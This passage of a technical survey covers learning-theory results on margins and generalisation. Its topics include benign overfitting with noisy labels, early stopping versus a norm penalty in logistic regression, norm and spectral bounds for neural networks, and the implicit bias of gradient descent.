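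Let a be the contribution of the first coordinate to the functional margin of a correctly labelled example. To reach a functional margin of 1, the example's own noise vector must supply the remaining 1 − a. On a flipped example the first coordinate contributes −a, so the noise vector must supply 1 + a. The coefficients of the two kinds of example in w are therefore (1 − a)/d and (1 + a)/d. Adding up what they contribute to the first coordinate gives

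a = (nv²/d) · ( (1 − η)(1 − a) − η(1 + a) ),  so  a = (1 − 2η) · nv²/(nv² + d).

Since a is below 1, all the coefficients are positive, so w is the maximum-margin classifier. On a new example, the first coordinate again contributes an amount a in favour of the correct label. Its noise vector is almost orthogonal to the memorised ones and adds a random amount of typical size √(nS/d), where S = (1 − η)(1 − a)² + η(1 + a)².

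The table uses n = 1,000 and η = 0.1. Its last column is the main term of the margin bound.

| Signal v | Noise dimensions d | Signal in score | Noise in score | Error on correct labels | 2R/(γ√n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.072 | almost 0 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.7% | 1.94 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0099 | 21% | 1.99 |
| 10 | 100,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 | 40% | 2.00 |
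| 30 | 100,000,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0031 | 1.2% | 1.99 |

In every row, w fits all the training labels, including about 100 wrong ones. It fits each wrong label using that example's own noise vector, which barely overlaps with new inputs. This is harmless if the dimension d is well above n ln n, so that the noise vectors hardly overlap, and the signal is strong enough to stand out from the memorised noise. For large d, the second condition requires v⁴n to be much larger than d. The bound is vacuous in every row, and it is 1.99 in both the third and the fifth, although their errors are 21% and 1.2%.

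*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) is one of the papers that proved benign overfitting for the maximum-margin classifier. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) covers classifiers with an offset and finds that the offset adds conditions on the dimension, which are strictest when labels are noisy. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, the new conditions follow from those the theory already required.

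Overfitting is not always benign, though. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) studies models with only mildly more parameters than examples. Interpolation does no harm in this setting when the labels are correct, but with noisy labels it can leave an excess error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and stopping training early provably does better. The paper illustrates this with a linear classifier trained on data with 40% label noise. In deep networks, overfitting also stopped being benign when random labels were added to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

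### Exact errors when the dimension grows with the sample

In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) calculated the test error instead of bounding it. They assumed Gaussian inputs and labels that depend randomly on ⟨θ, x⟩ for some fixed vector θ. Letting n and d grow together with d/n fixed, they found the exact limits of both the maximum margin and the test error.

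Their formula is simplest when the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and θ has length 1. If w has norm 1 and the cosine of its angle with θ is c, its margin on a fresh example is distributed like

c·yG + √(1 − c²)·Z,

where G is ⟨θ, x⟩ and Z is an independent standard Gaussian variable. For a target margin κ, take the average squared amount by which this quantity falls short of κ, counting zero where it doesn't fall short. The maximum margin is the largest κ for which some c between 0 and 1 keeps that average at or below (1 − c²)d/n. In effect, the d dimensions can repair a total shortfall of that size on the training sample. They can't do so on new data, so the test error is simply the probability that the expression above is zero or negative at the chosen c.

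In the special case of coin-flip labels, the best c is 0, and a positive margin becomes possible once d/n exceeds ½. The maximum margin is about 1.03 with two dimensions per example and about 2.65 with eight. The test error is ½ in both cases, so the wider margin comes entirely from having more dimensions in which to memorise the labels.

Montanari and colleagues compared three models. In the second, the label depends on more features than the classifier uses, and the unused features act as label noise. The third imitates a two-layer neural network with a fixed random first layer.

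| Model | Margin as features are added | Test error as features are added |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant features present | rises | rises towards ½ |
| Some relevant features missing at first | rises | falls, then rises |
| Random features | rises | falls |

The margin rises in all three models, so one can't tell from the margin which of them benefits from more features. The margin bound is above 1 in every case, even after Montanari and colleagues drop a constant factor of 4 from it. They say the bound fails because, when d is comparable to n, the margin on the sample is not close to its value on the whole distribution. The formulas for the first model closely matched the results of simulations with 800 features, averaged over 20 runs.

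The random-features result relies partly on the conjecture that the non-linear features behave like Gaussian ones with matching correlations, which simulations support. In the limit of very many features, the separating classifier behaves like a linear classifier of the original inputs that doesn't have to separate them. Each example has its own term uᵢ added to its margin, and the squares of these terms count towards the limit on the norm. This resembles the small model above, where each example's noise vector supplied the part of the margin that the signal did not.

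### Norm bounds for interpolating classifiers only

Norms may still be relevant despite these failures, because the basic bound loses constant factors both by covering every w of a given norm and by replacing the zero-one error with a ramp. Even a factor of two is too much for noisy data. One response is to consider only the vectors w that fit the sample perfectly, and to choose a loss whose best possible value already includes the noise.

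Koehler and colleagues took this approach in 2021 for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and Zhou and colleagues extended it to maximum-margin classifiers in 2022. Their guarantee is one-sided, unlike the two-sided uniform convergence that Nagarajan and Kolter criticised in 2019. Roughly, in the regression case, any w of norm at most B that fits the sample exactly has a mean squared error of at most B²R²/n on new data, with no constant in front.

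This can come very close to the noise level. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the best score for an input is 1 − 2η times its correct label, and the mean squared error of that score is 4η(1 − η), or 0.36 for η = 0.1. For the small model with 10,000 examples, v = 1,000 and d = 10⁸, applying the formula even though the first coordinate isn't Gaussian gives B²R²/n = 0.370 for the interpolating w, which is 0.01 above the optimum. Wherever w predicts the correct label wrongly, its score is at least 0.8 away from the best one, which adds at least 0.64 to the squared error. So w predicts the correct label wrongly on at most 0.01/0.64, or 1.6%, of inputs. The main term of the basic margin bound is 1.22 here, although both calculations use the same norm and R.

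The method needs a stronger signal than benign overfitting does. In the first row of the table above, B²R²/n is 0.68, which allows an error of 50% on the correct labels, although the actual error is almost zero. The scores in that row have the right signs but are too small for the squared error to be low.

### Early stopping as a limit on the norm

A classifier can also leave the wrong labels unfitted. In the example with 10,000 examples and v = 1,000, the classifier that uses only the first coordinate misclassifies about 1,000 training examples. Its margin bound is about 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.31, while the bound for the interpolating w is vacuous. The training error accounts for the noise, so the complexity term can go to zero as n grows.

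Gradient descent passes through classifiers of this kind on its way to separating the data. Wu and colleagues studied what happens if it stops there. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose eigenvalues have a finite sum tr(Σ). The labels follow a logistic model with a true weight vector w\*:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−⟨w\*, x⟩)).

The variance of ⟨w\*, x⟩ stays bounded, so even w\* makes errors at a constant rate. Because Σ has rank at least n, some w still separates the training data.

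They measure w in three ways. One is the test error and another is the logistic risk, the average logistic loss on new data. The third is the calibration error, the mean squared difference between the probability 1/(1 + e^(−⟨w, x⟩)) that w assigns to the label +1 and the true probability. The three are related by

excess test error ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic risk),

where "excess" means the amount above the value for w\*. If w and w\* predict different labels for x, their probabilities lie on opposite sides of ½. The expected cost of the wrong choice is then at most twice the gap between the two probabilities, which gives the first inequality.

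The proof that early stopping works begins with a lemma about gradient descent on any smooth convex loss. Write L̂ for the average training loss and T for the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If training starts at zero with a small enough step size, then for every fixed vector u,

‖w − u‖²/(2T) + L̂(w) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖²/(2T).

Each step increases ‖w − u‖² by at most twice the step size times L̂(u) − L̂(w), where L̂(w) is evaluated after the step. The training loss never rises, so summing these bounds over the steps gives the lemma.

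Suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than L̂(u). One step earlier the loss was higher than L̂(u), so by the lemma the norm of w was at most 2‖u‖, as in Shamir's proof. The last step adds at most 1 to the norm, so the final w has norm at most 2‖u‖ + 1 and fits the training data at least as well as u does. Shamir's comparison vector had to grow as the training loss fell, but here u can be w\*, so the bound on the norm stays fixed.

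The rest is a Rademacher argument. The logistic loss has slope at most 1, so for all w of norm at most W, the gap between training loss and logistic risk is of order W√(tr(Σ)/n), up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues then compare the risk of w with that of w\* in four steps:

| Step | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| From the risk of w to its training loss | Rademacher bound |
| From the training loss of w to that of u | zero or less, by the stopping rule |
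| From the training loss of u to its risk | Rademacher bound |
| From the risk of u to that of w\* | approximation error |

To cover cases where w\* has infinite norm, they take u to be the part of w\* in its k most important directions. The excess logistic risk is then at most of order

ln(n/δ) · √( max(1, tr(Σ)‖u‖²) / n ) + (variance of ⟨w\* − u, x⟩).

If k grows slowly with n, both terms go to zero. So with a well-chosen stopping time, gradient descent approaches the best possible logistic risk, test error and calibration for every problem in the model, even in infinitely many dimensions.

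The rate depends on how quickly the directions become less important. If the i-th eigenvalue is i⁻² and the i-th direction contributes i⁻² to the variance of ⟨w\*, x⟩, the excess risk shrinks like n^(−1/3), up to logarithms. If the contribution is instead i⁻⁴, the bound improves to n^(−1/2), and a more refined argument with later stopping gives n^(−2/3).

The guarantee is weaker for the test error than for the risk because converting excess risk to excess test error involves a square root. Suppose tr(Σ) = 1 and ‖w\*‖ = 2, so the stopped w has norm at most 5. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the basic Rademacher estimate of the excess risk is 2 · 5/√n. With 10,000 examples this is 0.1, which allows an excess test error of up to 45%. With a million examples it is 0.01, which allows up to 14%.

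The stopping rule also requires knowing w\*, so the theorem describes an ideally tuned stopping time. In practice, an analyst would choose the time with held-out data. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) shows a similar result for shallow neural networks. With early stopping, they can come arbitrarily close to the best possible error and calibration, even when the best error is not zero.

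### What goes wrong at convergence

If training never stops, the norm of w grows without limit, and so does the loss on test examples that w misclassifies. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic risk therefore goes to infinity and that the calibration error stays above a positive constant. For example, suppose an input has the label +1 with probability 0.7 and w predicts +1. As the norm of w grows, the predicted probability of +1 tends to 1, although 30% of such examples have the label −1.

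Rescaling w to a moderate size would keep the risk finite, and it would not change the test error at all. So the more important question is whether the final direction is a good one. Wu and colleagues answer it for a class of problems in which only k directions affect the label, n is at least of order k ln k, and the rank d of Σ is between two constant multiples of n ln(n) ln(1/δ). They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier then has an excess test error of at least order

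1 / √( ln(n) ln(1/δ) ).

Wu and colleagues explain that when n is much larger than k, the k informative directions alone cannot separate the noisy labels. An interpolating classifier must therefore also use the uninformative directions, which makes its predictions worse.

The following sketch estimates the excess test error from fitting noisy labels perfectly. Rescale the inputs so that every direction has variance 1, and let the informative part of w have norm 1. Whatever that part is, on its own it gives a constant share of the training examples a margin below −0.4. That share is at least 3.4% if ⟨w\*, x⟩ has variance 1. The uninformative part has to raise all these margins above zero. The noise vectors of the examples are nearly orthogonal and have squared length about d, so the uninformative part needs a squared norm of order n/d. This tilts w away from w\* by an angle whose square is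 of order n/d, and the excess test error is proportional to that square.

With d proportional to n ln n, the sketch gives an excess error of order 1/ln n, which is smaller than the stated 1/√(ln n). The last step of the written proof also seems to support only 1/ln n, because 1 − 1/√(1 + x) is about x/2 for small x, not of order √x. Both rates fall more slowly than any inverse power of n. Halving the lower bound from its value at 10,000 examples takes 10⁸ examples at the rate 1/ln n, and 10¹⁶ at the stated rate. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the required accuracy, provided, for instance, that w\* has a bounded norm.

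The result is compatible with benign overfitting, because the unavoidable tilt in the sketch shrinks as d/n grows, and the theorem concerns problems where d is only a logarithmic factor above n. The theorem also covers the best interpolating classifier, whereas gradient descent finds a particular one that may be worse. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error of the maximum-margin classifier doesn't shrink in some of these problems, especially when the eigenvalues of Σ fall off quickly.

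The simulation has d = 2,000 and n = 1,000. The i-th eigenvalue of Σ is i⁻². The first 100 weights of w\* are 1 and the rest are 0. Even w\* has a test error of about 29% on this distribution. During training, the logistic risk and the test error both come close to their optimal values, then rise again as gradient descent begins to fit every label. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so it can't be used to detect this rise.

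### Comparison with an explicit penalty

The usual way to keep the norm small is to add a penalty and minimise L̂(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖². Wu and colleagues compare its solution u with the gradient descent vector w at T = 1/λ. At the minimum, the gradient of L̂ is −λu. Combining this with the lemma and the convexity of L̂ gives

‖w − u‖² ≤ ½‖w‖².

The angle between w and u is therefore at most 45°, and the norm of w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of u. These bounds hold at every stopping time, for any smooth convex loss, so the risk guarantees for early stopping also apply to the penalised solution, with different constants. However, an angle of 45° is too large for w and u to count as the same classifier.

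On separable data, both paths approach the maximum-margin direction as T grows and λ shrinks. If the support vectors span the same space as all the training inputs, one can match each w with a penalised solution so that the distance between them goes to zero, even though both norms go to infinity. This condition holds in the high-dimensional case where every example is a support vector.

Without that condition, the distance between the paths can grow without bound. Wu and colleagues give an example with two positive inputs, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Only the first is needed to determine the maximum-margin direction. In this example, the distance from w to the nearest penalised solution grows at least like ln ln ‖w‖, which is far too slow to matter in practice. It is still unknown whether there are logistic regression problems where early stopping achieves a better rate than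 the penalty, or the reverse.

### When a larger margin is the wrong goal

In the case with 10,000 examples and v = 1,000, the interpolating classifier has a smallest margin of about 165. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a smallest margin of −1,000, because it gets every flipped label wrong. Maximising the smallest margin therefore selects the interpolating classifier, although the other one makes no mistakes on the correct labels and has the better guarantee. When some labels are wrong, the smallest margin mostly measures how strongly w fits the wrong ones.

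If the classes can be separated with a wide margin and the labels are correct, a larger margin remains a sensible goal, and Shamir's theorem shows that long training does no harm. If the labels are noisy but the dimension is far above n ln n and the signal is strong, memorising the errors does little harm, though it doesn't help either. With noisy labels and a dimension close to n ln n, training until w fits every label can make the test error worse. It is then better to aim for a wide margin on most examples and accept errors on the rest, either by stopping early or by adding a penalty.

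If the user needs probabilities as well as labels, training to convergence is wrong whenever the classes overlap, even if the overfitting is benign. Soudry and colleagues advise choosing the stopping time by validation error, which is reasonable when only the predicted labels matter. For probabilities, validation loss is the better guide, because it rises when w makes the predicted probabilities too extreme.

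## Carrying the argument over to neural networks

A neural network applies several weight matrices in turn, with a non-linear step between them. A network of K layers with a single output computes

f(x) = W_K [ … W₂ [ W₁x ]₊ … ]₊,

where [z]₊ replaces the negative coordinates of z with zero. This step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the coordinates it produces are the hidden units. The network predicts the sign of f(x), and the functional margin of an example is yf(x). The last layer is a linear classifier, but the margin bound doesn't apply to it directly, because training also chose the earlier layers that compute its inputs.

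Bartlett (1998) argued in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. The networks had sigmoid units, which are smooth versions of a step function, and the absolute values of the weights entering each unit summed to at most A. For two layers at a fixed margin, the test error exceeds the margin loss by at most about A³√(ln(d)/n), up to logarithmic factors, however many hidden units there are. The conference version, *For valid generalization*, covers K layers and replaces A³ with (cA)^(K(K+1)/2), where c is a constant. Even with c = 1 and A = 2, this factor is 8 for two layers and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten.

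### Why the layer norms multiply

Suppose a two-layer network computes f(x) = ⟨v, [Wx]₊⟩, where W has norm 4 and v has norm 3. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies every hidden unit by 10, because [cz]₊ = c[z]₊ for any c > 0. Dividing v by 10 then restores the original function. The norms are now 40 and 0.3, and the sum of their squares has risen from 25 to about 1,600, but their product is still 12.

Multiplying v alone by 10 multiplies both the functional margins and the product of the layer norms by 10. The natural normalised margin of a network is therefore yf(x) divided by that product, which removes the effect of scale, as for linear classifiers. One of the complexity measures in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) is proportional to 4^K divided by the square of this margin, with Frobenius norms for the layers.

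The product can still change if we rescale a single hidden unit. With W the 2 × 2 identity matrix and v = (1, 1), the product of the Euclidean norms is 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to about 10.1. A bound that holds for all weights at once applies to both versions, so an analyst can use the smaller product.

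### Peeling off one layer at a time

For a linear classifier, one use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounded the Rademacher complexity, because S was a signed sum of fixed inputs. For a network, applying the inequality to the last layer leaves a signed sum of vectors of hidden-unit outputs. These vectors depend on the weights of the earlier layers, so the bound still contains a maximum over those weights.

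Let g(xᵢ) be the vector that enters the last hidden layer, let wⱼ be the incoming weights of its j-th unit, and let uⱼ be wⱼ scaled to length 1. The squared length of the signed sum is

Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² · ( Σᵢ σᵢ [⟨uⱼ, g(xᵢ)⟩]₊ )².

If the layer's Frobenius norm is at most B, the weights ‖wⱼ‖² add up to at most B². The sum is at most B² times its largest squared bracket, so the bound does not depend on the number of units. A layer with one active unit can reach this bound.

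What remains is B times the largest value of |Σᵢ σᵢ[⟨u, g(xᵢ)⟩]₊| over unit vectors u and the earlier weights. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2. The contraction lemma removes the ReLU at no cost, because its slope is at most 1. This leaves a linear function of g(xᵢ), to which Cauchy–Schwarz applies again. Repeating these steps down to the inputs gives

complexity ≤ 2^(K−1) · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_K‖_F · R/√n,

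where each norm stands for the limit on that layer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this form. It contains neither the input dimension nor the width, but it doubles with every added layer.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir removed the doubling in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. They peel the layers inside an exponential, using the bound that the average of a maximum Z is at most (1/λ) ln E e^(λZ) for any λ > 0. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, because e^|z| ≤ e^z + e^(−z), but these factors are now inside the logarithm, so K layers add only K ln 2. With the best λ, the factor 2^(K−1) becomes √(2K ln 2) + 1, which for ten layers is about 4.7 instead of 512.

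The product of norms often grows exponentially with depth too. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, consider a network with K layers, each of rank r with all its non-zero singular values equal to 1. Each layer has Frobenius norm √r, so the required sample size grows like r^K.

Golowich and colleagues also give a bound with no explicit dependence on depth, but it requires further limits on the norms. Suppose the product of the Frobenius norms is at most 100 times the product of the spectral norms. Then at least one of the first 50 layers has a Frobenius norm at most 100^(1/50), or about 1.10, times its spectral norm, so its matrix is close to rank one. If we replace that matrix with its rank-one part, the layer passes on only a single number, and the later layers, however many there are, act together as one function of that number with limited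 slope. *On the Study of Sample Complexity for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) outlines this reduction to the first r layers. A larger r makes the replacement more accurate but leaves more layers to peel, and even with the best choice of r, the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

### Covering each layer

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced most of the Frobenius norms with spectral norms. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of Wᵢ, and let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is a reference matrix fixed in advance. Up to constants and logarithms, the test error is at most the margin loss plus

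R · C/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),  with C = s₁ ⋯ s_K · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The bound holds for every network and every γ at once. It also applies to multiclass problems, with no explicit dependence on the number of classes, if the margin is defined as the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Mᵢ can be zero, the initial weights, or, for architectures whose layers make small changes to their input, the identity matrix.

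The proof uses covers instead of peeling. A cover at resolution ε is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. For a single layer, the logarithm of the list's length is at most about (bᵢ times the size of the layer's inputs)²/ε². This follows from a lemma that Bartlett had already used in the 1990s, which approximates a weighted combination by an average of a few of its members.

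The rounding error in one layer grows by at most a factor of sⱼ in each later layer j, which gives the product of spectral norms. The logarithms of the list lengths add up over the layers. Some layers need a finer resolution than others, and choosing the resolutions that minimise this sum gives the exponents 2/3 and 3/2.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, proportional to the product of the spectral norms. This bound doesn't contain the second factor of C, so it doesn't show whether that factor is necessary. Magen and Shamir have a size-independent guarantee that needs only the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others. It builds on their earlier result, which requires an exponentially large sample. Even for a norm of 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, that result requires about 2¹⁰⁰ examples, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

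The noise argument for linear classifiers also applies to neural networks. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the resulting complexity as the product of the squared spectral norms sᵢ², multiplied by the sum of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/sᵢ². The bound also depends separately on the width H, because an H × H Gaussian noise matrix lengthens some vectors by a factor proportional to √H. Bartlett and colleagues showed that this bound never improves on theirs, apart from logarithmic factors.

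### Networks of nearly low rank

Ledent and colleagues combine norms with parameter counting. They split each weight matrix at a threshold on its singular values, then count parameters for the part above the threshold and use the norm for the part below. Sabato and colleagues treat the directions of the input similarly in their margin-adapted dimension.

Their bound measures a matrix by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, with p between 0 and 2. As p approaches 0, this sum approaches the rank. The required sample size depends on the product of R/γ and the spectral norms only through that product raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), so at p = 0 only logarithmic factors of it remain. In exchange, the bound depends explicitly on the width. The analyst can choose p for each layer after training.

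This comparison of the bounds uses ten 100 × 100 weight matrices of rank r, with all non-zero singular values equal to 1 and rows of equal length, and sets R/γ = 1 and Mᵢ = 0. The last two columns give the order of the required sample size, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Sample size grows like | r = 100 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 4^(K−1) · r^K | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹² |
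| Golowich and colleagues | K · r^K | 10²¹ | 10⁸ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | K³ · r · width | 10⁷ | 500,000 |
| Parameter count | K² · width² | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Ledent and colleagues, p = 0 | K² · r · width | 10⁶ | 50,000 |

At full rank, counting parameters gives a better bound than all three norm bounds, even though R/γ = 1 is the most favourable value for them. If R/γ were 10, the norm bounds would be a hundred times larger and the other two rows would stay the same. The spectral bound improves on a parameter count only when the weights have additional structure, such as low rank or closeness to the reference matrices.

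Training can favour such structure, because a penalty on the squared weights of a deep network favours low rank. Ledent and colleagues restate a theorem for networks without ReLUs, which compute a product A = W_K ⋯ W₁. For a given A, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is K times the sum of σᵢ^(2/K), where σᵢ are the singular values of A. Singular values (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) give the same Frobenius norm, but with ten layers the sum of σᵢ^(2/K) is 2 for the first pair and 1.07 for the second, which has lower rank.

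### A task where more units give a wider margin

In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) study a task simple enough that they can compute the margins. The input lists how often each number from 0 to p − 1 occurs among k numbers, and the label is their sum S modulo p. The network has two layers, with a sine in place of the ReLU and one output for each possible answer.

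Two hidden units are enough. If the first unit's weight on each number s is 2πs/p, it outputs sin(2πS/p). The second unit's weights are each larger by π/(2k), which shifts the total over the k numbers by π/2, so it outputs cos(2πS/p). For each answer a, the output weights can combine the two outputs into the score cos(2π(S − a)/p), which is highest when a is correct.

For p = 97, however, the nearest wrong answer scores only 0.0021 less than the correct one. Dividing this margin by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any answer gives a normalised margin of about 0.0015. A network can instead use 48 frequencies, with two units for each of S, 2S, 3S and so on up to 48S. The sum of the 48 cosines is 48 for the correct answer and −½ for every other answer, and the normalised margin is about 0.79. This network has 48 times as many units, and its normalised margin is more than 500 times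 as large.

Huang and Li proved that a sine network with a normalised margin of at least a constant has test error of order p/√n, up to logarithms, whatever its width. The first-layer weights need no limit because the inputs are whole numbers, so adding 2π to a weight doesn't change the network's output. Counting parameters gives a bound of order √(Hp/n) for H hidden units, so the margin bound is better only when H exceeds p. With two hidden units, counting parameters gives the better bound, of order √(p/n).

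The corresponding bound for ReLU networks is much weaker. For k = 3 it is nearly a million times larger, because the best ReLU solution in the proof has a tiny margin. Huang and Li attribute this to their construction and not to a limit of ReLU networks, since trained ReLU networks reach much larger margins.

### What gradient descent maximises

None of these bounds implies that training finds a large margin. Bartlett and colleagues listed whether it does as an open problem in 2017. Lyu and Li gave a partial answer in 2020 for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^K. ReLU networks without offsets have this property.

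Let θ be the vector of all the weights, mᵢ the functional margins, Λ = Σ e^(−mᵢ) the exponential loss and M = −ln Λ, which is never above the smallest functional margin. Consider gradient descent with very small steps, and let v be the velocity of θ. Homogeneity gives

⟨θ, v⟩ = K Σ e^(−mᵢ) mᵢ ≥ KΛM.

M grows at rate ‖v‖²/Λ, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at least ⟨θ, v⟩²/(‖θ‖²Λ). Once M is positive, which guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly, the two inequalities together imply that ln M grows at least K times as fast as ln‖θ‖, so M/‖θ‖^K never decreases.

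This ratio also limits the complexity term in the norm bounds, because the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most (‖θ‖²/K)^(K/2). But the argument shows only that the ratio does not fall, and it may be small when the network first fits the data.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) restates, for two-layer ReLU networks, what Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, proved about the limit. The direction of θ converges to a first-order stationary point, or KKT point, of the problem of minimising ‖θ‖² while keeping every functional margin at least 1. At such a point, θ is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the functional margins, and only examples with margin exactly 1 contribute. For a linear classifier, the gradients are the signed inputs, so this is the support-vector condition, which only the maximum-margin classifier satisfies. For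 a network, the problem is not convex, and a KKT point need not maximise the margin, even locally.

A small example shows the difference. Let f(x) = v₁[w₁x₁]₊ + v₂[w₂x₂]₊, with the single training input (2, 1) labelled +1. The largest possible value of f/‖θ‖² is 1, reached by using only the first unit. But if w₁ starts negative, the first unit outputs zero and its weights have zero gradient, so they never change. If w₂ and v₂ start positive, they grow without bound, and the ratio converges to ½, half the maximum, even though the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions.

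*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) shows both outcomes in a network with three parameters, f(x) = [wx + b]₊ + [−wx + b]₊ + g. The training inputs −1, 0 and 1 have labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear classifier can fit. If |w| remains above |b| throughout training, gradient descent converges in direction to (w, b, g) = (2, 0, −1), the maximum-margin solution, and the decision boundary approaches |x| = ½, halfway between the classes. If b falls to −|w| or below, neither hidden unit responds to any training input, and the loss stays above 1.9 for the rest of training. The paper's theorem allows large steps, whereas Lyu and Li's results for ReLU networks require infinitely small ones.

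The optimiser determines the norm, as it does for linear classifiers. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) obtain KKT points of margin problems in other geometries, but again do not guarantee that these points are global maxima.

### Very wide two-layer networks

In 2020 Chizat and Bach obtained a global maximum of the margin for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width. The result depends on the two layers' squared weights acting together as an ℓ1 norm. A hidden unit with incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ contributes vⱼ[⟨wⱼ, x⟩]₊, and rescaling the weights without changing this contribution can reduce ½(vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²) to |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ at minimum. The smallest total is therefore Σ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, which is the ℓ1 norm of a weighted vote among ReLU units whose incoming weight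 vectors have length 1. The network thus resembles boosting with every possible ReLU unit as a base classifier.

The margin problem is convex in the distribution of votes over units. Chizat and Bach showed that if the initial units point in all directions and training converges, the limit is the maximum-margin vote. Their theorem doesn't bound the training time or the number of units a finite network needs. The peeling argument shows that votes with total weight 1 have complexity at most 2R/√n, so a large margin in this norm guarantees a low test error for a network of any width.

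### Staying close to the initial weights

The linear theory applies most directly to a wide network whose weights barely move during training. Let f(x) = (1/√H) Σ aⱼ[⟨wⱼ, x⟩]₊, with H hidden units, fixed outgoing signs aⱼ, and initial wⱼ drawn from a standard Gaussian. As long as no unit switches on or off for an input x, f(x) is a linear function of the weights. Its feature vector φ(x) has a block aⱼx/√H for each active unit and zeros for the rest. The norm of φ(x) is at most the norm of x for any H, so R doesn't grow with the width.

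Suppose some unit vector separates these features with margin γ = 0.1. Reaching a training loss of 0.001 then moves the weights a total distance of at most about 140, by the argument from Shamir's proof. With 10⁸ units, a typical unit moves by about 0.014. Since ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ starts as a standard Gaussian for an input x of length 1, only about 1% of units switch on or off for that input. With 10,000 units, a typical unit could move by 1.4, and the approximation could fail.

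This rough calculation needs a very wide network, but the width depends on γ and hardly at all on n. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that, for a fixed γ, a width growing only as a power of ln n, ln(1/ε) and ln(1/δ) is enough for gradient descent to reach test error ε with about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε steps. The theorem covers a limited training time. If training continues, the weights grow without bound and eventually leave this regime, and Lyu and Li's result then describes the limit.

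The guarantee depends on the data having a wide margin in features that the random initial weights determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a theorem for this regime may explain convergence at large width but not how networks learn new features.

Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma gave an example in 2019 where this matters. The label follows an exclusive-or pattern in two coordinates, and the others are noise. In a simple version, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and y = x₁x₂. Four ReLU units are enough, because

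[x₁ + x₂]₊ + [−x₁ − x₂]₊ − [x₁ − x₂]₊ − [x₂ − x₁]₊ = 2x₁x₂.

The votes have total weight 4√2, so the normalised margin is 2/(4√2), about 0.35, for any d. Since R is √d, the margin bound needs a sample size of order d.

The fixed features, by contrast, don't favour the first two coordinates. In the limit of infinite width, they weight about d²/2 pairwise products equally, and x₁x₂ is only one of these. The normalised margin of a classifier that uses only this product shrinks like 1/d, while the features keep a constant length, so R²/γ² is of order d². Wei and colleagues proved that a classifier on these fixed features needs a sample of order d², while the full network needs only order d. With 1,000 coordinates, that is the difference between millions and thousands of examples, up to constants. But their result for the full network applies to the minimum of the loss plus a penalty on the squared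 weights, so it doesn't show that gradient descent without a penalty gains the same advantage.

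## Whether margins and norms predict the test error of trained networks

Researchers have tested generalisation bounds on trained networks since the 2010s. The tests are relevant to three separate questions: whether a bound is small enough to be useful, whether it ranks networks correctly by test error, and whether a large margin causes good generalisation. Bounds of 1,000 for one network and 2,000 for another guarantee nothing about either, because an error rate can't exceed 1, but the first network may still generalise better. A quantity can also rank networks correctly without affecting their test error, if both depend on something else.

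### Networks that fit random labels

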